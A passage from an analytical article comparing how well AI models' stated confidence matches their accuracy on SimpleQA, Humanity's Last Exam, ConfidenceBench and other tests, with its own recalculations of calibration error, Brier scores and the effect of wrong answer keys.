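On TriviaQA, the options raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence on easy questions, but that can't be the full explanation. In his results, GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time with the options, so even 100% confidence on every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.044. Nearly half of the error must therefore come from underconfidence. This is the hard-easy effect again, and it means that a model's calibration on TriviaQA is a poor guide to its calibration on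 SimpleQA.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI published SimpleQA's questions and confidence prompt, so anyone could repeat the 2024 test on a newer model. But public results of this kind seem scarce for the closed flagship models of 2025 and 2026. Haas and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but recorded only whether each answer was right, wrong or not attempted. Readers can therefore follow accuracy and the rate of declined questions from OpenAI's 2024 results into 2025, but not stated confidence, which OpenAI also reported.

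A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. The table shows results on SimpleQA Verified for two pairs of OpenAI reasoning models. In one pair, the models differ sharply in how often they decline.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |

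GPT-5 mini gave less than a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, but also a quarter fewer right ones. Results differed little between the larger pair of models. Anthropic's models already declined often in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus declined 39.6% of SimpleQA questions and Claude 3 Haiku 75.3%. Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions in the Verified set. How often a model declines seems to depend on the developer and the model at least as much as on the release date.

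GPT-5 mini's restraint is notable because the benchmark's headline score rewards guessing. That score, the F-score, combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. If a model attempts *a* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, the score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{N + a}.$$

Attempting one more question with a chance *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it tends to raise the score *F* whenever *p* is above *F*/2. GPT-5 mini scored 24.6%, so guessing would have helped its score on any question where it had more than about a 12% chance of being right. Training aimed at this score is therefore unlikely to explain why it declined most of the questions.

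The stated confidence figures for 2026 flagship models come from a different kind of test. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines models that work as agents to answer questions, in a "clean" condition and in one where the evidence is buried. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its mean confidence on these was 98.5%, and 82.9% were right. With buried evidence, it was almost as confident and about as accurate. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

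Sol's gap of 0.16 is much smaller than GPT-4o's ECE of 0.45 on SimpleQA, but the tasks are too different for that to show progress. Sol's gap was 91% of its error rate, compared with 69% for GPT-4o in Chhikara's test, so its percentages gave almost no warning of its errors. Fable 5's results on the same task show that a 2026 model can do much better.

Small open models still state very high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

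## Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam from GPT-4o to the models of late 2026

Public results for stated confidence on SimpleQA stop early, but those for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) cover models from 2024 to late 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, published this test of 2,500 expert-level questions in January 2025. Scale AI has since run more than 50 models on it. On 24 November 2026, GPT-4o ranked last on Scale AI's leaderboard, with 2.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 89%, while the top model had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%.

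Calibration error has more than halved, but nearly all of the drop comes from higher accuracy. Mean stated confidence was roughly 92% for GPT-4o and roughly 94% for the top model.

### The questions and the scoring

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) give the fullest description of the test in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, and most of the rest are on the sciences, engineering and the humanities. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the others need a short, exact answer.

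Contributors tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and tested questions without images on two more OpenAI models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed this filter. Human reviewers then narrowed these to the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

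The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence score. It is instructed to record 100% if it finds no score, which can change the measured calibration error a good deal. Suppose a model gets 20% of all questions right. It states 50% confidence on nine-tenths of the questions, but gives no score on the rest and gets all of those wrong. Its calibration error would be 28% on the questions with a score and 41% on the whole test.

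Scale AI computes the RMS calibration error with code from PixMix, a 2022 paper on image classifiers, and reports it as a percentage. All the figures are based on the confidence that chat models state, so they do not measure how much tuning worsens calibration.

### Accuracy and error by release

The figures in the table come from the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The table names a model only where another published list gives the same two figures for that model. Two of the highest-scoring entries are unnamed because they have no such match.

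| Model | Released | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 4.6% | 88% | 93% |
| o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 7.8% | 75% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 18.1% | 57% | 75% |
| o3 | 2025 | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 72% | 94% |
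| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47% | 83% |
| Muse Spark | 2026 | 40.6% | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 46.4% | 51% | 97% |
| Not identified | Listed after May 2026 | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
| Not identified | Listed after May 2026 | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

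The leaderboard does not give mean stated confidence, so the last column estimates it by adding the calibration error to accuracy. An RMS error over all answers is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so for an overconfident model the estimate should be equal to mean confidence or somewhat above it.

Scale AI has published the true mean for four OpenAI models, and the estimates are slightly too low for all four. The estimate is 91% for o1 (true mean 93%), 93% for o3-mini (96%), 75% for o4-mini (77%) and 54% for o3 (55%). The estimate could be too high for a model whose overconfidence varies a lot between confidence levels.

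### A model that always states 95%

If a model states the same confidence *c* on every question and has accuracy *a*, all its answers have the same confidence, and its calibration error is simply

$$\text{error} = |c - a|.$$

The next table applies this to a model that always states 95%.

| Accuracy | Error if confidence is always 95% | Error of the listed model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 92% | 89% (GPT-4o) |
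| 25.3% | 70% | 50% (GPT-5) |
| 46.4% | 49% | 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| 54.8% | 40% | 39% (not identified) |

Someone could reproduce three of the four listed calibration errors to within about three points without knowing anything about the models' confidence. GPT-5 is the only clear exception.

The whole leaderboard gives a similar result. Of its 55 entries, 53 include a calibration error. Grouping them by accuracy gives these averages:

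| Accuracy group | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9% | 86% |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5% | 79% |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5% | 86% |

From the lowest group to the highest, accuracy rises by 35 points and calibration error falls by the same amount, while estimated mean confidence is unchanged. The models are grouped by accuracy rather than release date, and the lowest group probably includes some small recent models, but every model in the highest group joined the leaderboard after August 2025.

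The newer models have a smaller overconfidence gap on this exam because they answer more of its questions correctly, and that improvement may not carry over to other questions. If a model's stated confidence stayed at 94% on a new exam that was as hard for it as HLE was for GPT-4o, its calibration error would again be about 90%.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, including miscalibration on HLE. If that test uses the leaderboard's calibration error, the confound affects the index too, because a model can get a safer score just by answering more questions correctly.

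### Changes within each developer's models

Stated confidence has changed differently at each of the three developers with several models in the table. Google's models show no decline, with estimates of 93% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The estimate for Anthropic's models fell from 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for Claude Sonnet 4 and has stayed between 80% and 83% since.

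Estimated mean confidence changed most among OpenAI's models. It was 93% for o1 and 55% for o3, which came out four months later. It then rose to 75% for GPT-5, 81% for GPT-5 Pro and 82% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of these models belong to different product tiers, so small differences mean little, but the drop at o3 and the later rise are both large.

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025. Twelve models with a listed calibration error have since overtaken it, and ten of them have a higher estimated mean confidence than GPT-5. On this evidence, leading models have not become less confident over the past year.

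Two features of the test make the older models look worse by comparison. One is the filter that contributors' questions had to pass, in which a single right answer from a model was usually enough to exclude a question. As with SimpleQA, choosing questions that certain models get wrong exaggerates those models' overconfidence. This affects GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, but not later models. The filter can't explain why o3 stated so much less confidence than o1, because it affects accuracy rather than stated confidence.

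The HLE questions have also been public since January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists models released after that date separately because their developers had access to the questions. A model trained on the answers would have higher accuracy on HLE, and so a lower calibration error, without being better calibrated elsewhere. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions to detect this, but its leaderboard gives no results for that set.

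### Two models with the same accuracy

Accuracy cannot explain the difference in calibration error between two neighbouring entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 46.44% accuracy and a calibration error of 51%, while the unidentified model just above it has 46.50% accuracy and a calibration error of 20%.

A model with accuracy of about 46% that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 54%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost certainly stated close to 100% on most questions. The other model's mean confidence is very unlikely to be outside the range of 26% to 67%. This is the clearest sign on the leaderboard that a strong 2026 model can state much lower confidence than competing models.

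An error of 20% does not show that the model states lower confidence when its answers are wrong. It would get the same error if it stated 66% confidence on every question. The error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the model might be underconfident on average. Scale AI would have to publish the model's mean confidence and AUROC to settle these questions.

The entry's score of 46.50% is also impossible on the full set of 2,500 questions, because each question is worth 0.04 percentage points. Scale AI may have rounded the score, since the margin of error is exactly 2.00 points, or it may have tested the model on fewer questions. An unnamed entry with one irregular score is weak evidence for a trend.

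### Why o3 had a lower error than o1

Scale AI's *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines one sudden improvement by comparing four OpenAI reasoning models on HLE. It also computes the calibration error each model would have had if its confidence scores were random numbers between 0 and 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
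|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 85% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 83% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 59% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 35% | 34% | 36% |

Stated confidence fell between o1 and o3. Their accuracy differs by 12 points, but calibration error fell by 49 points. o1 gave high confidence scores on most questions, while o3 spread its scores almost evenly over the whole scale.

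But lower confidence scores are not necessarily more informative. Replacing o3's scores with random numbers would have raised its calibration error by only two points, a difference Han and colleagues do not consider significant. When they sorted the answers into ten confidence levels, they saw no strong relation between confidence and accuracy. They point out that on a test where most models score low, a model can reduce its error just by stating lower confidence.

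A model with o3's accuracy could easily beat the random baseline by stating 20% confidence on every question. The plot of accuracy against confidence is therefore better evidence about o3 than the comparison with random scores.

To test whether o3 was less confident about everything, Han and colleagues then gave the same four models GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that they all answer almost perfectly.

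| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24% |

On these easy problems, o3 was underconfident and had by far the largest calibration error, at 24%. This is about twice the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy because some of its confidence scores were below 50%, and squaring gives such large gaps more weight.

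When the researchers also asked the models to explain their confidence scores, o3's low scores disappeared, its mean confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell by 15 points to 9%, although it didn't give the explanation. Results for the other three models barely changed, except that o1's accuracy fell by three points. A calibration error that changes this much with a few extra words in the prompt is not a stable property of the model, and the leaderboard uses one fixed prompt for every model.

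The models' stated confidence was somewhat sensitive to difficulty. From GSM8K to the harder HLE, mean confidence fell by 29 points for o3 and 22 for o4-mini, compared with 7 for o1 and 4 for o3-mini. Accuracy fell much further, by more than 75 points for every model. Within HLE, o3's confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors smaller than they should be

Three of the calibration errors that Han and colleagues report are too small to be correct under the usual definition. The RMS error cannot be less than the overconfidence gap, but o1's error is 83% and its gap is 85%. The errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also below their gaps, by more than rounding can explain.

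The random baselines have the same problem. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and has no relation to accuracy *a*, the expected result is

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\int_0^1 (u-a)^2\,du} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)^2}.$$

This gives 51% for o1, 47% for o3-mini, 43% for o4-mini and 41% for o3. The published baselines are four to six points lower.

One possible reason is that the calculation leaves out the bin with the most confident answers but still divides by the total number of answers. *AugMix*, an earlier paper that shares authors with PixMix, puts 100 predictions in each bin, which would make 25 bins on HLE. Leaving out one bin would multiply o1's error by about √(24/25), or 0.98, reducing it from 85% to the published 83%. The random baselines would fall to about 48%, 43%, 40% and 38%, closer to the published values but still one to three points too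 high.

This explanation is a guess based on the published numbers, and Han and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The scoring code is public, so anyone can check how it treats the last bin. If the same code produced the leaderboard, the calibration errors listed there are probably all a few points too low. That would not change the comparison between GPT-4o and the current leaders, since every model's error would be too low.

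### Wrong answer keys

Some model answers that count as confident mistakes may be right. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for science, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

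The exam's developers arrived at lower figures. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. They attribute much of the difference from FutureHouse's estimate to method. Counting a question as flawed whenever a single reviewer objected would raise the 18% figure to 25%. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the official answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

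Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that models had failed, which probably increased the share with wrong answer keys. If 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and a model can answer 80% of the other 970, the filter removes 776 sound questions and leaves 194. Nearly all of the 30 faulty questions survive, because a correct answer does not match a wrong key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 3% to about 13%.

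Wrong keys raise the calibration error of strong models more than that of weak ones. Let *t* be the share of questions a model truly answers correctly and *w* the share of wrong keys, and assume that wrong keys are spread at random and that the model never matches one. Measured accuracy is then

$$a = (1 - w)\,t,$$

which understates true accuracy by *wt*. With *w* = 15.4%, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from 2.7% to 3.2% after correction, and the top model's from 54.8% to about 65%. With the same stated confidence, GPT-4o's calibration error would stay close to 89%, but the top model's would fall from 39% to about 29%. The leaderboard may therefore understate how much the overconfidence gap has shrunk. As before, the correction acts through accuracy and gives no sign that newer models state lower confidence.

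In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba tried to correct the whole exam. They combined expert review with repeated attempts by several models. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Because they checked the questions and worked solutions for faults as well as the answers, some questions outside the 668 may have had correct answers.

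Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam than on the original. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If their confidence stayed the same, their calibration errors would fall by roughly 7 to 10 points, close to the correction calculated above for the top model.

Zhai and colleagues also found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or answer key. If models are more confident on questions with a wrong key, those errors cause some of the apparent overconfidence at high confidence levels. If they are less confident on faulty questions, they may be detecting the faults. Either way, a plot of accuracy against confidence on the original exam would misrepresent how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

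### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The exam's developers now update a revised version, HLE-Rolling, with corrections from the community. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the release of 17 September 2026 also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. The developers intend researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling once leading models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the accuracy beyond which wrong answer keys prevent further gains. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, that ceiling is around 85%, and a model that knew every answer and stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15%.

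Results on the revised exam are not directly comparable with results on the original. If a model's confidence stays the same, correcting the answer key tends to raise its accuracy and lower its calibration error, while substituting a harder question tends to do the opposite. A fair comparison would require testing the older models on the revised exam.

On 22 September 2026 the developers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, an overview from October 2026, lists accuracy and margins of error for HLE-Diamond but no calibration error. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has an accuracy of 53.2% ± 3.1 points. The announcement of the September version of HLE-Rolling gives no calibration results either.

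Even on the original exam, calibration figures are no longer complete. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, the only entry marked as new in November 2026, is listed with 46.1% accuracy but without a calibration error. Two models with almost the same accuracy have calibration errors of 20% and 51%, so Sonnet 5.5's accuracy gives little idea of how confident it was.

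## Independent tests that give older and newer models the same questions

Several researchers have given older and newer chat models identical questions and prompts, which makes their results easier to compare than those of separate studies. Anthropic's Claude models improved on two of three tests. OpenAI's models improved greatly on one small test but not on a larger one where all the models were about equally accurate. None of these tests includes base models, so they do not measure how much chat tuning worsens calibration.

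### Claude and Gemini models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 four-option questions for their benchmark ConfidenceBench, which they keep private so that developers cannot train on them. The set has 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, words at specific places in well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered the whole set three times and stated how likely each answer was to be right. A volunteer with internet access also answered every question, with one minute for each. The team does not describe removing questions that models could answer, so the test should avoid the bias against older models in SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

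The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. The last column of the table gives the score a model with the same accuracy would get if it always stated that accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equals accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
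| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
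| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

The imaginary model is perfectly calibrated, but at accuracy *a* its Brier score is still *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A real model's Brier score can also improve just because the model is right more often. For example, Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score than Opus 4.1, although its ECE is slightly worse.

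The same effect makes one of the paper's comparisons misleading. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that five models score worse than random guessing, which gets 0.1875. One of them is Opus 4.1, yet it answered two thirds of the questions correctly. A perfectly calibrated model that had the same accuracy and gave every answer the same confidence would have scored 0.220, which is even worse.

Comparing the last two columns removes the direct effect of accuracy. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, the Brier score fell by 0.088, while the imaginary model's score fell by 0.038. Higher accuracy therefore explains a little over 40% of the improvement, and the rest came from better use of the confidence scale. Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5 by 0.038 despite slightly lower accuracy, so accuracy explains none of that gain. Its ECE barely changed, which suggests most of the gain came from better discrimination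 between right and wrong answers rather than lower overconfidence.

Opus 4.6 may have little calibration error left on this test. With 200 questions, random variation alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 was, on average, underconfident on all four kinds of question.

Google's results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has less than half the ECE of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its accuracy is 13 points higher. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the worst Brier score and ECE of all 15 models, much worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or more than 80% on nearly every question, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Flash-Lite is a cheaper tier than Flash, so it isn't a direct successor to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its results show that a recent model can still be severely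 overconfident.

The prompt probably helped all the models because it defined 25 as a random guess among the four options. That is close to the right confidence for the quarter of the questions whose answers were unknowable. Models mostly stated 25% on those questions and were right somewhat more often than that. Someone who asks a chatbot an open question gives it no such hint. ConfidenceBench also includes only one generation of OpenAI models, so it cannot show whether those models have improved.

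### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested two OpenAI models released about two years apart. Each model was given three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45. It had to match the answers to labels giving the writers' age and gender, and state its confidence in each match. The style of the answers is misleading, because the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one and the 45-year-old wrote a casual one about hockey tickets. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

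The accuracy, confidence and gap in the table are from the version of the task that gave no information about the source of the answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness covers four versions of the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | +0.60 | −0.273 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +0.01 | −0.015 |
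| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −0.27 | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +0.10 | −0.143 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +0.38 | −0.207 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.65 | +0.015 |

The gap is confidence minus accuracy, so a change in the gap splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta\text{confidence} - \Delta\text{accuracy} = -0.22 - 0.38 = -0.60.$$

The reported gaps differ by 0.59 because of rounding. Nearly two thirds of the fall came from higher accuracy and just over a third from lower confidence. If Sol had stated 86% confidence, as GPT-4o did, its gap would still have been 0.23. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, a model with constant confidence could reproduce most of the fall in calibration error.

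But the drop in confidence may depend on how Lee asked the models for their confidence. In another version of the task, the models divided 100% among the three labels for each answer. Lee measured how even the split was using entropy, which is zero if one label gets everything and 1.58 bits if all three get the same share. Entropy averaged 1.34 bits for GPT-4o and 1.25 for Sol, so GPT-4o spread its probability slightly more evenly. For entropy to average 1.34 bits, GPT-4o's highest percentage must have averaged about 62% or less, far below the 86% it stated in the first version.

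In this version, GPT-4o's first choice was right 34% of the time and Sol's was right 62% of the time. GPT-4o's gap was therefore at most about 0.28, and Sol's was at most 0.05. Sol still did better, but on this prompt that was because it was more accurate, and there was no sign that it had become more cautious.

Sol's gap of almost zero in the first version is also partly a coincidence. When Lee added a sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience, Sol's accuracy rose to 84%. When she said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, it fell to 54%. Over all four versions with a single stated confidence, Sol was mildly underconfident, averaging 62% confidence and about 68% accuracy. GPT-4o was still overconfident by about 56 points.

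A small gap between confidence and accuracy does not make confidence useful for finding mistakes. Sol was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Only Fable 5 showed a positive relationship between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. Fable 5 was also badly underconfident, with confidence 27 points below its accuracy.

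Sol declined to guess in 15 sessions, 12 of them in the version that mentioned the biology final, while GPT-4o never declined. Some of Sol's replies explained that anonymous writing does not reliably reveal age or gender. Lee considers the overall pattern consistent with deliberate training for calibration and abstention, but the experiment provides no evidence about how OpenAI trained either model. DeepSeek V4 is also recent and had the largest gap of all, so the change between OpenAI's models does not extend to all recent models.

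The experiment uses only three texts on one topic, so each model worked on the same puzzle repeatedly, about 40 times for each OpenAI model in the first version. The texts are also unusual because their style suggests the wrong writer. Lee calls the work a case study and warns against treating its accuracy figures as typical.

### Judges with nearly equal accuracy

A better test of whether newer models state more suitable confidence would compare models that are right equally often. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), a study of models that grade the output of other models, comes close. In one part, Hsiao gave ten models 2,700 source texts, each paired with a statement, and asked whether the source supported the statement and how confident they were.

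Hsiao measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported statements and its accuracy on unsupported ones. The calibration error is a version of ECE with the same number of answers in every bin. In the plain prompt, Hsiao asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and described what each range means. A second prompt added a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and should look for reasons it might be wrong.

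| Model | Balanced accuracy, plain prompt | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
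| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.9% |

The four GPT models came out between August 2024 and March 2026. Their accuracy differs by about one point, and their calibration error shows no steady improvement. The newest has the highest error, with and without the warning. The Claude Sonnet models got slightly worse with each release on the plain prompt, although Sonnet 4.6 used more of the confidence scale than its predecessors. The two Gemini models were the only ones to show an improvement from older to newer.

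The calibration error does not show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident. But the warning against overconfidence reduced it in all ten models, so the original error was probably mostly overconfidence. The warning also told models to be especially careful before answering "False", so part of the reduction may have come from correcting a lean towards that answer.

The flat accuracy may reflect the test rather than the models, since GPT-5.4 is far more capable than GPT-4o on most other tests but has the same score here. If some of the human labels are wrong, those errors would limit accuracy and make a rightly confident model look overconfident, as wrong answer keys do on Humanity's Last Exam. The results therefore show no sign of improvement in the GPT and Sonnet models, but they are weaker evidence that these models got worse.

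Changing the prompt had about as much effect as changing the model. The warning cut GPT-5.4's error from 12.7% to 7.1%, below GPT-4o's error on the plain prompt. Hsiao also tried a longer prompt that combined the warning with an instruction to argue for both answers before choosing. With this prompt, the older models lost an average of 1.8 points of balanced accuracy, while the newer ones gained 0.7. Newer models could therefore follow instructions to be cautious without making more mistakes, though they were not more cautious by default.

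Hsiao found clearer progress in a separate test on the quality of summaries, where the stated confidence of successive GPT models agreed more and more closely with experts' ratings. This agreement depends on how confidence ranks the summaries, and the ranking can improve while average confidence remains too high.

### Predicting success before a coding task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave GPT, Claude and Llama models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely they were to succeed before they attempted them. The team compared these predictions with the models' actual success in separate runs.

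Every model was overconfident. Within the Claude family, the gap between stated confidence and the share of tasks solved shrank with each step up in general ability, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend. Barkan and colleagues order the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks, including the one that supplied these tasks, so the order may not match release dates. The gap can also shrink because a model solves more tasks, so the Claude trend alone does not show that later models stated lower confidence.

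Discrimination, or how well a model separates the tasks it can solve from those it cannot, also tended to improve across the Claude models, but showed no such trend in the GPT or Llama families. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models.

The team wanted the models to state their confidence before attempting the task, so it switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it. Otherwise, those models could have solved the whole task before stating their confidence. The results may therefore not describe how these models behave in normal use.

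The second experiment tested whether failure makes models more cautious. Each model received nine coding tasks in a row, and could accept or decline each one. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. The team chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each one it accepted. By the end, every model still predicted success on more than half of the tasks. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made larger profits, mainly because they learned to decline more tasks. They became only slightly better at recognising which tasks they could solve.

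The Claude trend looks less encouraging on longer software tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every action, with up to 70 actions per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

### Scores that penalise confident errors

An ECE treats ten errors at moderate confidence much like five at very high confidence, although the second group may do more harm. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score to capture the difference. They imagine a user who accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least some threshold *t*. Rejecting an answer earns nothing, accepting a right one earns 1, and accepting a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*), so a more cautious user loses more from an error. Averaging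 over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a score for an answer with stated confidence *s*:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A right answer at 99% confidence scores only slightly higher than one at 90%, but a wrong answer loses 3.62 points at 99% and 1.40 at 90%. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The score also shows differences that ECE misses. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688), but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26 because Llama made more of its errors at close to 100% confidence.

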